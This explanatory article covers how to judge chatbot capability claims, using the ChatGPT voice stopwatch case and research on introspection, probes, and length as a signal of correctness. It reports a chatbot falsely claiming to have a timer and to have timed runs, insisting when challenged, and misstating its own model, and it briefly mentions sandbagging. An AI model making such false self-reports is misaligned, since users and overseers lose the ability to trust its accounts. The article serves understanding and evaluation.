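# How to judge whether a chatbot can do what it claims, from its explanations and self-reports

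## What a chatbot's failure can mean

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. Many of its answers include self-reports, which are statements about its own abilities, limits, actions or reasons. For example, it may say that it can read a photo, that it has checked a source, or that it failed because a file was too large. After a chatbot fails, the user often has little besides its self-report to go on, and has to decide how much that reveals about whether the chatbot could ever have done the task.

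### The stopwatch case

In spring 2026 a TikTok creator known as Husk asked the voice mode of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to time him while he ran a mile, and a few seconds later told it to stop. Landymore describes what followed in *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*. ChatGPT gave a time of over ten minutes, and when Husk objected, it promised that this was the real time and that it had added no extra seconds. Husk told it that it could admit it if it was unable to time him. It invited him to double-check and promised that it was doing its best. When he asked once more whether the time was ten minutes, it answered "Yup!"

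Laurie Segall, who hosts the podcast *Mostly Human*, showed the clip to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman called it a known issue, said the voice model "doesn't have the tools to, like, start a timer", and guessed that a fix would take perhaps another year. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* reported the remark on 10 April 2026.

According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It'll Take Another Year*, ChatGPT described timekeeping as one of its basic capabilities. Husk then played it Altman's answer, and it replied that Altman meant some other voice models. The Mary Sue adds that when Husk told it Altman meant this model specifically, it again replied that it definitely had a timer. Husk asked it to time one more mile and announced almost immediately that he had finished. ChatGPT gave his time as 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

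Both times are plausible for someone who had really run a mile, which suggests that the model produced a likely answer without measuring anything. The clips come from an entertainer who looks for such failures, and they do not show how often the voice mode got a time wrong. The same weakness appears in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, whose writer urged readers to try it with a ten-minute timer for baking cookies. Altman's remark is stronger evidence than more clips would be, because he was giving an unflattering description of how his own company had built the product.

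In July OpenAI replaced the model in those clips with GPT-Live as the default. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) claims "a better sense of time" for the new model but doesn't mention a timer or give a measurement. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced no timer or stopwatch between 27 August and 30 November, a period that included the GPT-Live-1.1 update of 15 October. They did announce that the two older voice modes would end on 11 December, except for video and screen sharing. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, lists web search, memory, images and the user's own plugins (add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other programs) among the things GPT-Live can use. It doesn't list a timer, although a plugin could conceivably supply one. No outlet appears to have published a timer test of GPT-Live. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI had confirmed the gap for April's voice model but had not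 announced that GPT-Live closes it. Anyone with a phone's stopwatch can check whether it does on their own account.

### The parts of a chatbot product

Altman's explanation depends on the difference between a language model and the product around it. The model takes in text or sound and generates a likely continuation, piece by piece. It has no internal clock. The provider adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and is usually hidden from the user. The system prompt may list the available tools, which are separate programs the model can call, such as a clock, a web browser or a file reader.

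For a chatbot to run a stopwatch, the provider has to supply a clock program, and the model has to receive a description of the program so that it can call it. When the user says "go", the model has to send a request to the clock, not just answer "timer started". When the user says "stop", the model has to fetch the reading and repeat it correctly. A failure at any of these steps looks the same to the user, because a language model can produce the words "timer started" whether or not a timer has started. If Altman's account is right, the stopwatch failed in April because the provider had not supplied a clock program.

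Many products also contain several models and use some rule to choose which one handles a request, which is called routing. The original version of ChatGPT Voice, as OpenAI describes it, chained three models: one transcribed the user's speech, a second wrote a reply and a third read the reply aloud. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, did all of this in a single model but had to wait for the speaker to finish. GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time and passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to another model in the background, which at launch was GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) offers outside developers the same arrangement. The voice model delegates reasoning and actions to whatever models and tools it is paired with, so two apps with the same voice model may differ in what they can do.

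Voice chatbots used to rely on a separate, very small model, called a "turn detector", to judge when a user had stopped talking. *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*, by the OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani, explains that the detector cut the speaker off if it guessed too soon, and that the large language model started work only after the detector had decided. A user might have blamed the language model for the interruption, but the turn detector had caused it.

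Users can tell little from a chatbot's name about which model is answering them. ChatGPT's voice mode before GPT-Live ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted when GPT-Live came out. Typed chats had switched to newer models long before. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* pointed out the mismatch when typed chats could already use GPT-5.1. Good written answers from ChatGPT were therefore no good reason to expect equally good spoken ones. The model can also differ between typed chats. Since October 2026, OpenAI has given paying users GPT-6 Sol and users of the Free and Go plans GPT-6 Luna. According to Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*, paying subscribers who reach a usage limit are switched to a fallback model, so the same person can get different results from the same request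 on the same day.

### Capability as a success rate

Because so much depends on the configuration, "Can ChatGPT keep time?" has no single answer. A capability is better understood as a rate, namely the share of attempts at a stated task that a chatbot completes successfully under stated conditions:

capability = P(success | task, conditions)

The conditions include the product, its version, its tools and the instructions it receives. An answerable version of the question might be, "How often does ChatGPT Voice on a Plus account, with GPT-Live-1.1 and no plugins, report the length of an interval between thirty seconds and five minutes to within two seconds?"

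Most of a chatbot's abilities work only some of the time. A capability gap exists when the success rate is too low to be useful even though the user has described the task well and supplied the needed inputs. The success rate needed depends on the task. Someone who wants ideas for a title can accept four bad suggestions in five, but a timer that fails one time in five is too unreliable for boiling eggs.

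One failure does not establish a gap between what a chatbot claims and what it can do. A chatbot that succeeds nine times in ten will still fail one first-time user in ten. Failures on social media are even weaker evidence, because people tend to film failures rather than successes. OpenAI says more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT by voice or dictation each week. If each of them made one request and only one request in 10,000 went wrong, there would still be more than 15,000 failures that week, any of which could become a popular video.

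A single success proves just as little. If Husk had run his mile at an ordinary pace, an invented time of ten minutes might have passed for a correct measurement. He exposed the invention by choosing a case where the likely answer was far from the true one.

### What can cause a failure

At least six ordinary causes can lie behind a failed request, and some of them have nothing to do with a capability gap.

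A chatbot may fail because it lacks a tool or an input. The April voice mode lacked a clock program. A small one would have fixed the problem, but users couldn't supply it by rewording their requests, so the limitation was real for that product. A missing input is often easier to fix. For example, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's Live voice cannot currently find files in ChatGPT Library, where the product stores a user's files. If someone asks Live about a lease stored there, the same question may work once they attach the lease to the chat.

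A chatbot can also fail because the task is beyond the model's ability. Gizmodo observed in April 2026 that most models struggled to tell the time from a picture of a clock. In such a case, the model has the picture and a clear request, and nothing prevents it from answering, but it gets the answer wrong. Newer models may do better, which is another reason to give a version and a date with any statement about what chatbots cannot do.

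Some abilities work only part of the time. For example, a user might ask for a travel plan without flights, get one, and then find a flight in the revised version twenty messages later. Engadget lists forgetting instructions in long conversations among the weaknesses that remained after GPT-6's release. It also cites tests of 18 older models, which tended to become less reliable as the input grew longer, but cautions that this result may not apply to GPT-6.

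A single clip often doesn't show whether a chatbot lacks an ability or has an unreliable one. The day after GPT-Live came out, Husk asked it how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen". It answered two, but the correct answer is four. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reports this and a second user's attempt, in which the model miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". Failures on two words make it likely that GPT-Live-1 was poor at counting letters, but they don't show whether it failed nearly always or one time in three.

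A chatbot can misread an unclear request and give a good answer to a question the user did not ask. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Voice interprets words like "tomorrow" using the time zone of the user's device or browser, so a traveler whose laptop is still set to home time may hear a museum's opening hours for the wrong day. If the chatbot answers correctly once the traveler names the date and the city, it could look up opening hours all along. The failure is hard to spot because, as Engadget notes, a chatbot tends to choose its own interpretation of a request and follow it confidently.

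Chatbots also have limits on how much they can produce. Someone who asks for a translation of a long book chapter may receive only the first part because the reply has reached its maximum length. Voice conversations have limits too. OpenAI allows Plus subscribers three hours of Live in any 24 hours of ordinary chat use, and a call can also end when it reaches the maximum session length or the context limit, which is the amount of conversation the model can take in at once. The company promises a notice "when possible", so a conversation may sometimes stop without the user learning why.

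A chatbot may also fail to do a task because its provider forbids it. For example, ChatGPT will not read a bedtime story in the voice of a child's grandfather, because OpenAI restricts GPT-Live to a fixed set of voices and has added safeguards against imitating real people. The refusal doesn't show whether the underlying model could imitate him.

In principle a model could also perform below its ability on purpose, a possibility that researchers study under the name of sandbagging.

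Different causes can produce the same reply. A chatbot might say "I'm not able to do that" because it lacks a tool, the task is forbidden or a file never arrived, and it may say the same when it could do what the user wants.

### Claims, denials and abilities

What a chatbot says about a task and what it can do can combine in four ways.

| | It can do the task | It cannot do the task |
|---|---|---|
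| **It says it can** | accurate claim | false claim |
| **It says it cannot** | false denial | accurate denial |

The columns need a cutoff because capability is a success rate. For the eggs, "can" might mean succeeding 99 times in 100. False claims also include a chatbot saying it has done something it has not. In the stopwatch case, the voice falsely claimed both to have a timer and to have timed a run. A model can make such errors because it generates statements about itself the same way it generates other text, without necessarily checking a list of its working parts.

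When a chatbot wrongly says it cannot do something, the mistake is harder to notice than when it wrongly says it can. A false claim of ability leads to an attempt, which may visibly fail, but after a denial most people give up or turn to another program, so the mistake stays hidden. For example, a chatbot might say it cannot open web pages although its search tool is switched on. The user then copies the page in by hand and never finds out that this was unnecessary.

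Landymore argues that a product without a timer should turn down requests for one. That is hard to dispute in the stopwatch case, but a provider that made its model quicker to say no in general would probably get fewer false claims and more false denials. It would be better to give the model correct information about its tools, so that its answer changes when the tools change.

### When an explanation counts as evidence

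Suppose that a chatbot has failed at a task and then gives an evasive reply, for instance one that changes the subject. The reply is evidence of a missing capability only to the extent that such replies are more common when the capability is missing than when it is present and the failure had some other cause. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(sign | capability missing) ÷ P(sign | capability present)

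A ratio of 1 means that the sign carries no information. Above 1 it points toward a missing capability, and below 1 toward a capability that is present. To use the ratio, one starts from the odds before seeing the sign and multiplies:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

As an example with invented numbers, consider 200 chatbot failures, of which 100 happen because the ability is missing and 100 happen for another reason, although the ability is present. Before reading the reply to one of these failed requests, a user would put the probability that the ability is missing at 50%. The chatbot gives evasive replies in 60 of the first 100 cases and 40 of the second 100. Of the 100 evasive replies, 60 therefore occur where the ability is missing, so reading an evasive reply raises the probability from 50% to 60%.

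The evasive reply raised the user's estimate that the ability was missing from 50% to 60%, a small gain for a reply that may have felt like a confession. Getting from 50% to 95% in one step would take a ratio of 19. If the user had good reason to think that the ability was missing in only 10% of such cases, the same reply would raise the estimate to about 14%. A straight reply would lower the estimate from 50% to 40%, because its ratio with the invented rates is 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67.

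The ratios for several evasive replies can be multiplied only if, whether the ability is missing or present, one evasive reply does not make another more likely. Three replies with a ratio of 1.5 each would then give 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and a probability of 77% if the odds were even to begin with. The condition is doubtful within a single conversation, because the model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so an evasive first answer may well lead to an evasive second one.

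People usually don't know the denominator of the fraction. Husk's clips show what the voice mode said when it had no timer, but not what it would have said with a working timer and a user who disputed the result. In that situation, "I promise I'm giving you the real time" would have been a reasonable thing to say. If a chatbot is equally likely to claim to have a timer whether or not it has one, the ratio for the claim is 1, and the chatbot's confidence should not change the user's belief about whether it has a timer.

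The likelihood ratio suits a sign that is either present or absent. For signals that vary by degree, such as the length of an explanation or the chatbot's stated percentage confidence, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the signal puts a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure in the right order. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

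Five tasks are enough to work one out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot states its confidence before each task:

| Task | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | success |
| B | 80% | failure |
| C | 70% | success |
| D | 60% | success |
| E | 40% | failure |

Pairing each of the three successes with each of the two failures gives six pairs. A pair is correct when the success has the higher confidence. Task A has higher confidence than both failures, B and E, which makes two correct pairs. C and D each have higher confidence than E but lower confidence than B, which adds two more. Four of the six pairs are correct, so the AUROC is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. A tie would count as half a correct pair.

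The same measure can compare cases where an ability is missing with cases where it is present. For the invented evasive replies it comes to 0.60. In 36% of pairs the missing ability goes with the evasive reply and the present ability with the straight one, and another 48% are ties, which contribute half their number. (That this equals the 60% probability found earlier is an accident of the round figures.)

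AUROC depends only on the order of the chatbot's confidence figures, not on their size. If the chatbot had stated 50, 40, 30, 20 and 0% for the five tasks, the AUROC would still be 0.67, even though these figures average 28% and the original ones average 68%. The actual success rate was 60%. A signal with a high AUROC can help a user choose which answers to check first, but it doesn't show how many are wrong.

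## Where a chatbot's statements about its abilities come from

A user asks a chatbot whether it can turn a photo of a receipt into a spreadsheet, and it replies, "I can do that." Several things could have made that reply likely, including the text the model learned from, the system prompt with its list of tools, the conversation so far, a general picture of how AI assistants behave, and signals inside the model that vary with its chance of success. Any of them can produce the same reply, but they tend to go wrong in different ways. A user can sometimes narrow down the source by changing a setting or opening a new chat.

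### Training text

A language model first learns from a large collection of text, most of which people wrote before the model existed. The collection includes years of articles and forum posts about older chatbots that could not browse the web or look at a picture, but it cannot describe the finished model. In a later stage called post-training, developers train the model on example conversations and may teach it some facts about itself. Those facts also go out of date when the provider adds or removes a tool.

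Chatbots typically err by denying an ability that older systems lacked. For example, a chatbot with a working web search may say that its knowledge stops at a certain date. If the product has a switch for web search, the user can ask the same question in two new chats, one with search on and one with it off. Getting the same answer both times suggests that the chatbot's statement does not depend on whether search is available.

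Training can also lead a chatbot to make a true statement about itself without any self-inspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly says it is a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to say so. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, counts a self-report as grounded only if it would change when the thing it describes changed. A chatbot whose claim to read PDFs is ungrounded would make the same claim whether or not its file reader worked, so the claim is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1).

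### The system prompt and the tool list

The system prompt is usually a better basis for statements about tools, because the provider can update it on the day a tool changes. It can still be wrong or incomplete, or describe a different part of the product from the one the user is talking to. The resulting errors tend to be specific and to recur in new chats, but they may not appear in another app that uses the same model.

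In September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode misidentified its underlying model when Husk, the creator of the stopwatch clips, again asked it to count the Es in "seventeen". *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the voice mode said it ran on GPT-6, which it called "pretty much" the smartest model out there, and then counted three Es instead of four. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that ChatGPT Voice was still using the older GPT-Live-1, and that it could pass a question to a more powerful model but had not done so in the clip. Husk asked why a user's objection would not make it pass the question on, and the employee called that a "good point".

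Landymore's report does not include the voice model's instructions, so the cause of the false name is uncertain. The model may have confused itself with its partner. OpenAI had promised in July to keep replacing the model that works behind GPT-Live with newer ones, and according to *One model talks, another one thinks*, the two models share the conversation's context but run separately. A system prompt could correctly mention GPT-6 as part of the product, and the voice model could then repeat the name as its own. Husk may also have brought up GPT-6 earlier in the conversation. Training text is a less likely source because GPT-Live-1 came out when its partner was still GPT-5.5, although people were writing about a future GPT-6 long before it existed.

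Anyone who believed the chatbot would have taken the clip as evidence about GPT-6, but it was evidence about GPT-Live-1. The employee's reply deserves more weight than the chatbot's because employees can look up which model a product uses. For most users, the nearest equivalent to an employee's reply is the provider's help page or release notes.

### The conversation so far

As with evasive replies, a chatbot's earlier claim can make further claims of the same kind more likely. In the September clip, ChatGPT spelled "seventeen" aloud correctly but still said it had three Es. When Husk pointed out that it had just spelled out four, it said "Alright" but gave the same answer. The conversation now contained both the correct spelling and the wrong total, and the next reply matched the wrong total.

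Leading questions can have a similar effect. A chatbot may say it can't open links when asked "You can't open links, can you?" but try to open one, or claim to have tried, when told "Open this link for me." If its statement about an ability reverses when the wording changes, the conversation is probably responsible. Asking a neutral question in a new chat removes most of this influence, but a memory feature that carries notes between chats can still affect the answer.

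Even a complete record of a failure does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) tested whether models could find the step where a system of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, had gone wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step in 51% of the algorithm-generated cases and 25% of the hand-crafted ones. GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52% and 36%, and none of seven small open models exceeded 22% on the first set or 11% on the second. The models were examining other programs' failures, but a chatbot explaining its own mistake in a long conversation has a similar task. A statement like "I went wrong when I read the second table" could be a guess based on the same text the user can read, even if it sounds like a memory.

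### A general picture of AI assistants

When a model has no more specific information about its abilities, it can say what an AI assistant would plausibly say. Assistants in advertisements, help pages and fiction set reminders and remember birthdays, so a chatbot may promise to "remember that for next time" in a product without a memory. A sign of the mistake is that the promise is generic. The product has no saved reminder for the user to open or change.

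*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report on large language models (LLMs), found signs of such role-playing with a test that does not depend on self-reports. In its Delegate Game, a model is given a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The experimenters had already tested the model alone on every question, so they could check whether it passed to the teammate the ones it tended to get wrong. They measured this with a correlation, where 1 would mean that the model passed exactly the questions it had got wrong, and 0 would mean that its choices were unrelated to whether it had answered correctly.

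Most of the models scored above 0, but the highest score was 0.32. Surface cues, such as the length of a question, may account for part of these scores. The report found that models also followed outward signs of difficulty that did not predict their own mistakes, which it describes as an inclination to "play a part". Eight of 11 models raised their accuracy above chance by delegating multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so with factual questions that needed a short written answer. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

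A companion experiment tested whether models can anticipate their own answers. The experimenters told a model that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed reliably, the model would have to work out what it had said before. Several models changed their answer more often than they did when told only that the earlier answer had been lost. The experimenters suspect that most of them did so without working out their earlier answer, for instance by choosing more randomly.

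### Signals inside the model

The scores in the Delegate Game suggest that models have some internal signal of how likely they are to succeed. Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, can look for this signal directly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to use these numbers to predict whether a model would solve a problem, before it had written any of its answer.

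They gave small open models mathematics and programming problems and recorded which ones each model solved. For each model they then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that gives every activation a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations at one point near the end of the prompt, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. Training adjusts the weights until solved problems tend to get high scores and failed ones low scores. The researchers tested each probe on problems not used in its training, and compared it with a predictor based only on which words each problem contained.

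| Model and task | Problems solved | AUROC, probe | AUROC, words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, medium reasoning | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, high reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The Qwen mathematics model had one attempt at each problem. GPT-OSS-20B had five attempts, and its most frequent answer counted as its result. The programming model also had five attempts, and at least one solution had to be correct.

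The mathematics results were clearly better than those of the words-only predictor. The programming result is less impressive than it looks, because the words-only predictor scored 0.86 on those problems.

GPT-OSS-20B solved more problems when it wrote a longer chain of reasoning, but its success became harder to predict, probably because much of the work that decides the outcome happens after the probe takes its reading. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the highest reasoning setting, so part of the signal may have survived in a form that a linear probe misses. But the non-linear probe did worse than the linear one on a related task, predicting how often the model would solve each competition problem.

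On competition problems for which the researchers had students' results, the predictions of linear probes on the same activations correlated with human difficulty at 0.83 to 0.87, but with the model's own success rate at only 0.40 to 0.64. A chatbot that calls a problem tricky may therefore be correct about how hard it is for people but not about how hard it is for the chatbot. Lugoloobi and colleagues worked with small models on mathematics and code, and did not check whether a probe trained on one subject works on another. Their results do not show that a commercial chatbot has a similar signal for tasks such as editing a photo.

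Even where such a signal exists, it may not affect what the chatbot tells the user. The probe is a separate program trained on hundreds or thousands of problems with known results. The model's own training may not have linked the same pattern to the words "I'll probably get this wrong". A pattern in the middle of the model affects a sentence only if the later layers use it in choosing words.

### Addition and familiar names

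Anthropic's researchers have traced some of these internal steps and compared them with the model's own account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the approximate sum. Another worked out the last digit, using a feature (an internal pattern with a recognizable role) for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Combining the two results gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one.

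The model's description of how it added the numbers did not match what it had done, though it would be a good instruction for a pupil. The description probably came from the many explanations of addition in the training text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the last-digit feature was also active when the model worked out years in citations and values in spreadsheets. The model used this method widely but did not mention it when asked, so a chatbot's correct answer does not guarantee that its explanation of how it reached the answer is correct.

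The same study found a mechanism that affects whether the model says it can answer. By default, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to decline questions about people, but features for familiar names switched this tendency off. The model answers questions about Michael Jordan, for example, because his name is familiar. The name of Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist, can also be familiar enough to switch off the default even if the model lacks the particular fact, and the model may then invent one.

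Lindsey later stressed that the check for a known name appears to work separately from the retrieval of facts about the person. Whether the model answers therefore depends on a real internal signal, but that signal reflects familiarity with the name. A chatbot might say "I can set a timer" for a similar reason, since timers are a familiar subject, but the study did not test claims about abilities.

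### Putting words in the model's mouth

Conversation alone cannot settle whether a model has access to its own internal states, because a model without access can still make up a convincing account. Lindsey therefore changed a model's internal state and checked whether its report changed too. He recorded the model's activations on a prompt about a word, such as "dust", subtracted the average for other words, and used the difference as a pattern for the concept of dust. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

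Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial models claimed to detect one. A "yes" from Opus 4.1 was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" was weak evidence against one because the model missed about 80% of them. If the chance of an injection was 50% beforehand, a "no" lowers it only to about 44%.

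Another experiment is closer to a situation users meet. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that or if it was an accident. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test and added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Adding the pattern after the answer did not have this effect, and adding the pattern for a random other word did not have as strong an effect.

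So the model's answer to "Did you mean that?" depended partly on its earlier activations as well as the visible text. But when it accepted the word, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind, although the real cause was the experimenter. A user who asks a chatbot whether it meant to delete a paragraph may get an answer based partly on its earlier activations, followed by an invented reason.

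Other researchers have since found the injection effect in models whose internal workings can be inspected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites replications by Vogel in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and by Lederman and Mahowald in open models. Lederman and Mahowald also examined a simpler explanation, that an injection makes the text the model is reading look improbable and the model reacts to that. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites a related objection from a study in which models that reported injections could not reliably tell them from matched changes to the text they were reading. This suggests that the models detect anything unusual, rather than injections specifically.

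A general alarm would explain how a model notices that something has happened, but it would not so easily explain how the model names the right concept. A bias toward saying "yes" also seems an unlikely explanation. Lindsey found no rise in "yes" answers when he injected the same patterns during unrelated questions. Godet, also cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found detection above chance in a task that did not ask for a yes or no.

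*Latent Introspection* gives another example of information that a model holds but doesn't report. Qwen-32B usually denied that anyone had injected a concept, yet the probabilities it assigned to possible answers shifted when someone had. In this model and two others, the signal weakened in the final layers, just before the model chose its words. Training can apparently bring out more of this information. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa gave models a small amount of extra training, after which the models detected up to 95.5% of injected concepts without false alarms and correctly named 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in the training. How well a chatbot reports on such states may therefore depend as much on its developer's choices as on its capability.

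### How much a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic's interpretability researchers in July 2026, investigates which internal patterns a model can talk about. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how much a pattern of activations raises the chance that the model will produce that word now or later, averaged over a thousand sample texts. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted, but the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

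The paper concludes that models can report and reason with a small set of patterns, but do much more processing that they cannot report. This would fit the addition example, in which the model gave the right sum but not the steps. When the researchers suppressed the reportable set, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. A fluent self-description is therefore no sign that the model is drawing on this set. Post-training also added reactions to the set from the point of view of the assistant that the model plays, such as "BUT" when someone attributed words to the assistant that went against its preferences. The lens is only approximate, and its basic form misses concepts that have no single entry in the vocabulary.

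The evidence suggests that chatbots have some knowledge of themselves. Some of their reports change when researchers change their internal state, and some of their choices reflect what they actually know. But the evidence does not show that a chatbot can reliably examine its internal state and report what it finds. Lindsey describes failure as the norm even for the best models he tested, and his experiments dealt with injected concepts, not abilities. Even if its introspection improved, a model could not use it to learn whether its product includes a timer or a file reader, because those are separate programs.

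### What a numeric rating measures

A user might ask a chatbot to rate itself from 0 to 9 because a number can look more objective than a sentence. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) examined what such ratings measure in eight open models, using 100 ten-turn conversations with each. They built probes for four emotion-like states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. At every turn, they read the probe for a state, asked the model to rate that state, and read the probe again as the model began to answer.

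The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Even for the combinations of model and state where a higher probe reading clearly went with a higher rating, the reading from before the question accounted for only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the reading after it. Over the ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while their probe readings fell.

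Asking the question moved the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations (a measure of how much the readings normally vary) compared with the start of an ordinary next reply. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far, so the effect was not specific to questions about feelings. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But the rating was linked more closely to the state in question than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and larger models did no better.

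Martorell and Bianchi did not study ratings of ability or confidence. Their largest model had 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. If ratings of confidence work in the same way, a chatbot that answers "8" after finishing a translation may be reporting a state that arose when the user asked for the number, rather than one present while it translated.

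## What the length of an answer or explanation shows

A chatbot's rating of itself depends partly on the question that prompts it. The length of a reply is easier to observe because the user doesn't have to ask a further question. People often read meaning into length, since a rambling reply can sound like an attempt to hide ignorance and a detailed one can sound well informed.

Whether either impression is justified depends on whether the long text is the answer itself, the reasoning trace (text that some models write before they answer), or the explanation a chatbot gives after a failure. Several research groups have compared the length of answers and traces with their correctness, but their results may not apply to explanations of a failure.

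### Wordy answers to short questions

*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) examined whether language models use more words when they are unsure. The researchers gave 14 models questions whose correct answers had at most three words, and told the models to reply as concisely as possible. They counted any reply of more than three tokens (words or pieces of words) as verbose. When asked for the size of a dataset, which was 3,029, a model replied "It is very large". When asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, the model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit", though the correct answer was bunny costumes.

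Zhang and colleagues called this "verbosity compensation" and compared it to the way people hesitate when they are uncertain. The verbose replies repeated the question, listed several possible answers, stayed vague, or added unrequested details or formatting. Every model did this on every set of questions, but the rates varied widely. On average, 14% of Llama 3 70B's replies were verbose, compared with 74% of Mistral 7B's.

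The verbose replies were often worse. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, concise replies scored 27.6 percentage points higher than verbose ones. The score was the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply. This scoring favors longer replies, so it does not explain the gap. Verbose replies also came with greater uncertainty on all five sets of questions. The researchers measured uncertainty in open models from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and in closed models from how much the answers varied when they asked the same question repeatedly.

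The link between longer replies and errors doesn't show that uncertainty caused the extra words, since a hard question could lead to both. The link was also found in models that had been told to be brief, so a reply of four words could count as verbose. In an ordinary chat, a long answer may be what the user wanted. A user can recreate the original conditions by asking for only a name or a number. If the chatbot then lists three candidates, the answer is worth checking.

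### Longer outputs and wrong answers

Later studies looked at reasoning models, which can write thousands of words of reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, proposed using the length of the trace to estimate whether the answer is correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports their results as an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The range was only 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, which had no reasoning training. Devic and colleagues concluded that reasoning training makes length informative.

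Althoubi tested this explanation by comparing two Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off. The test also included four other models, for a total of eight counting each Qwen3 mode separately. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, shorter outputs were more often correct, and the AUROC of output length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929. The average was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without it. The highest value came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. Althoubi had predicted in writing that the link would be stronger with reasoning, and reports that the prediction failed.

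Althoubi suggests the format of the answer as an alternative explanation. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where a solution may take a few lines or several pages, but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The two sets of results are compatible, because Devic and colleagues used knowledge and multiple-choice questions, on which the length of replies varied little.

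Lucky guesses also limit how well any signal can predict whether a multiple-choice answer is correct. For example, Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions right. If it guessed at random on every question it could not answer, 53% of its correct answers were luck. Nothing in the output would distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even a signal that perfectly separated these guesses from its other answers would reach an AUROC of only 0.735.

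Length also predicted correctness less well outside MATH-500. Its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four sets of problems, depending on the model. A user who has learned that a chatbot's long algebra solutions tend to be wrong therefore has little reason to expect the same in history or tax law.

### Differences between models

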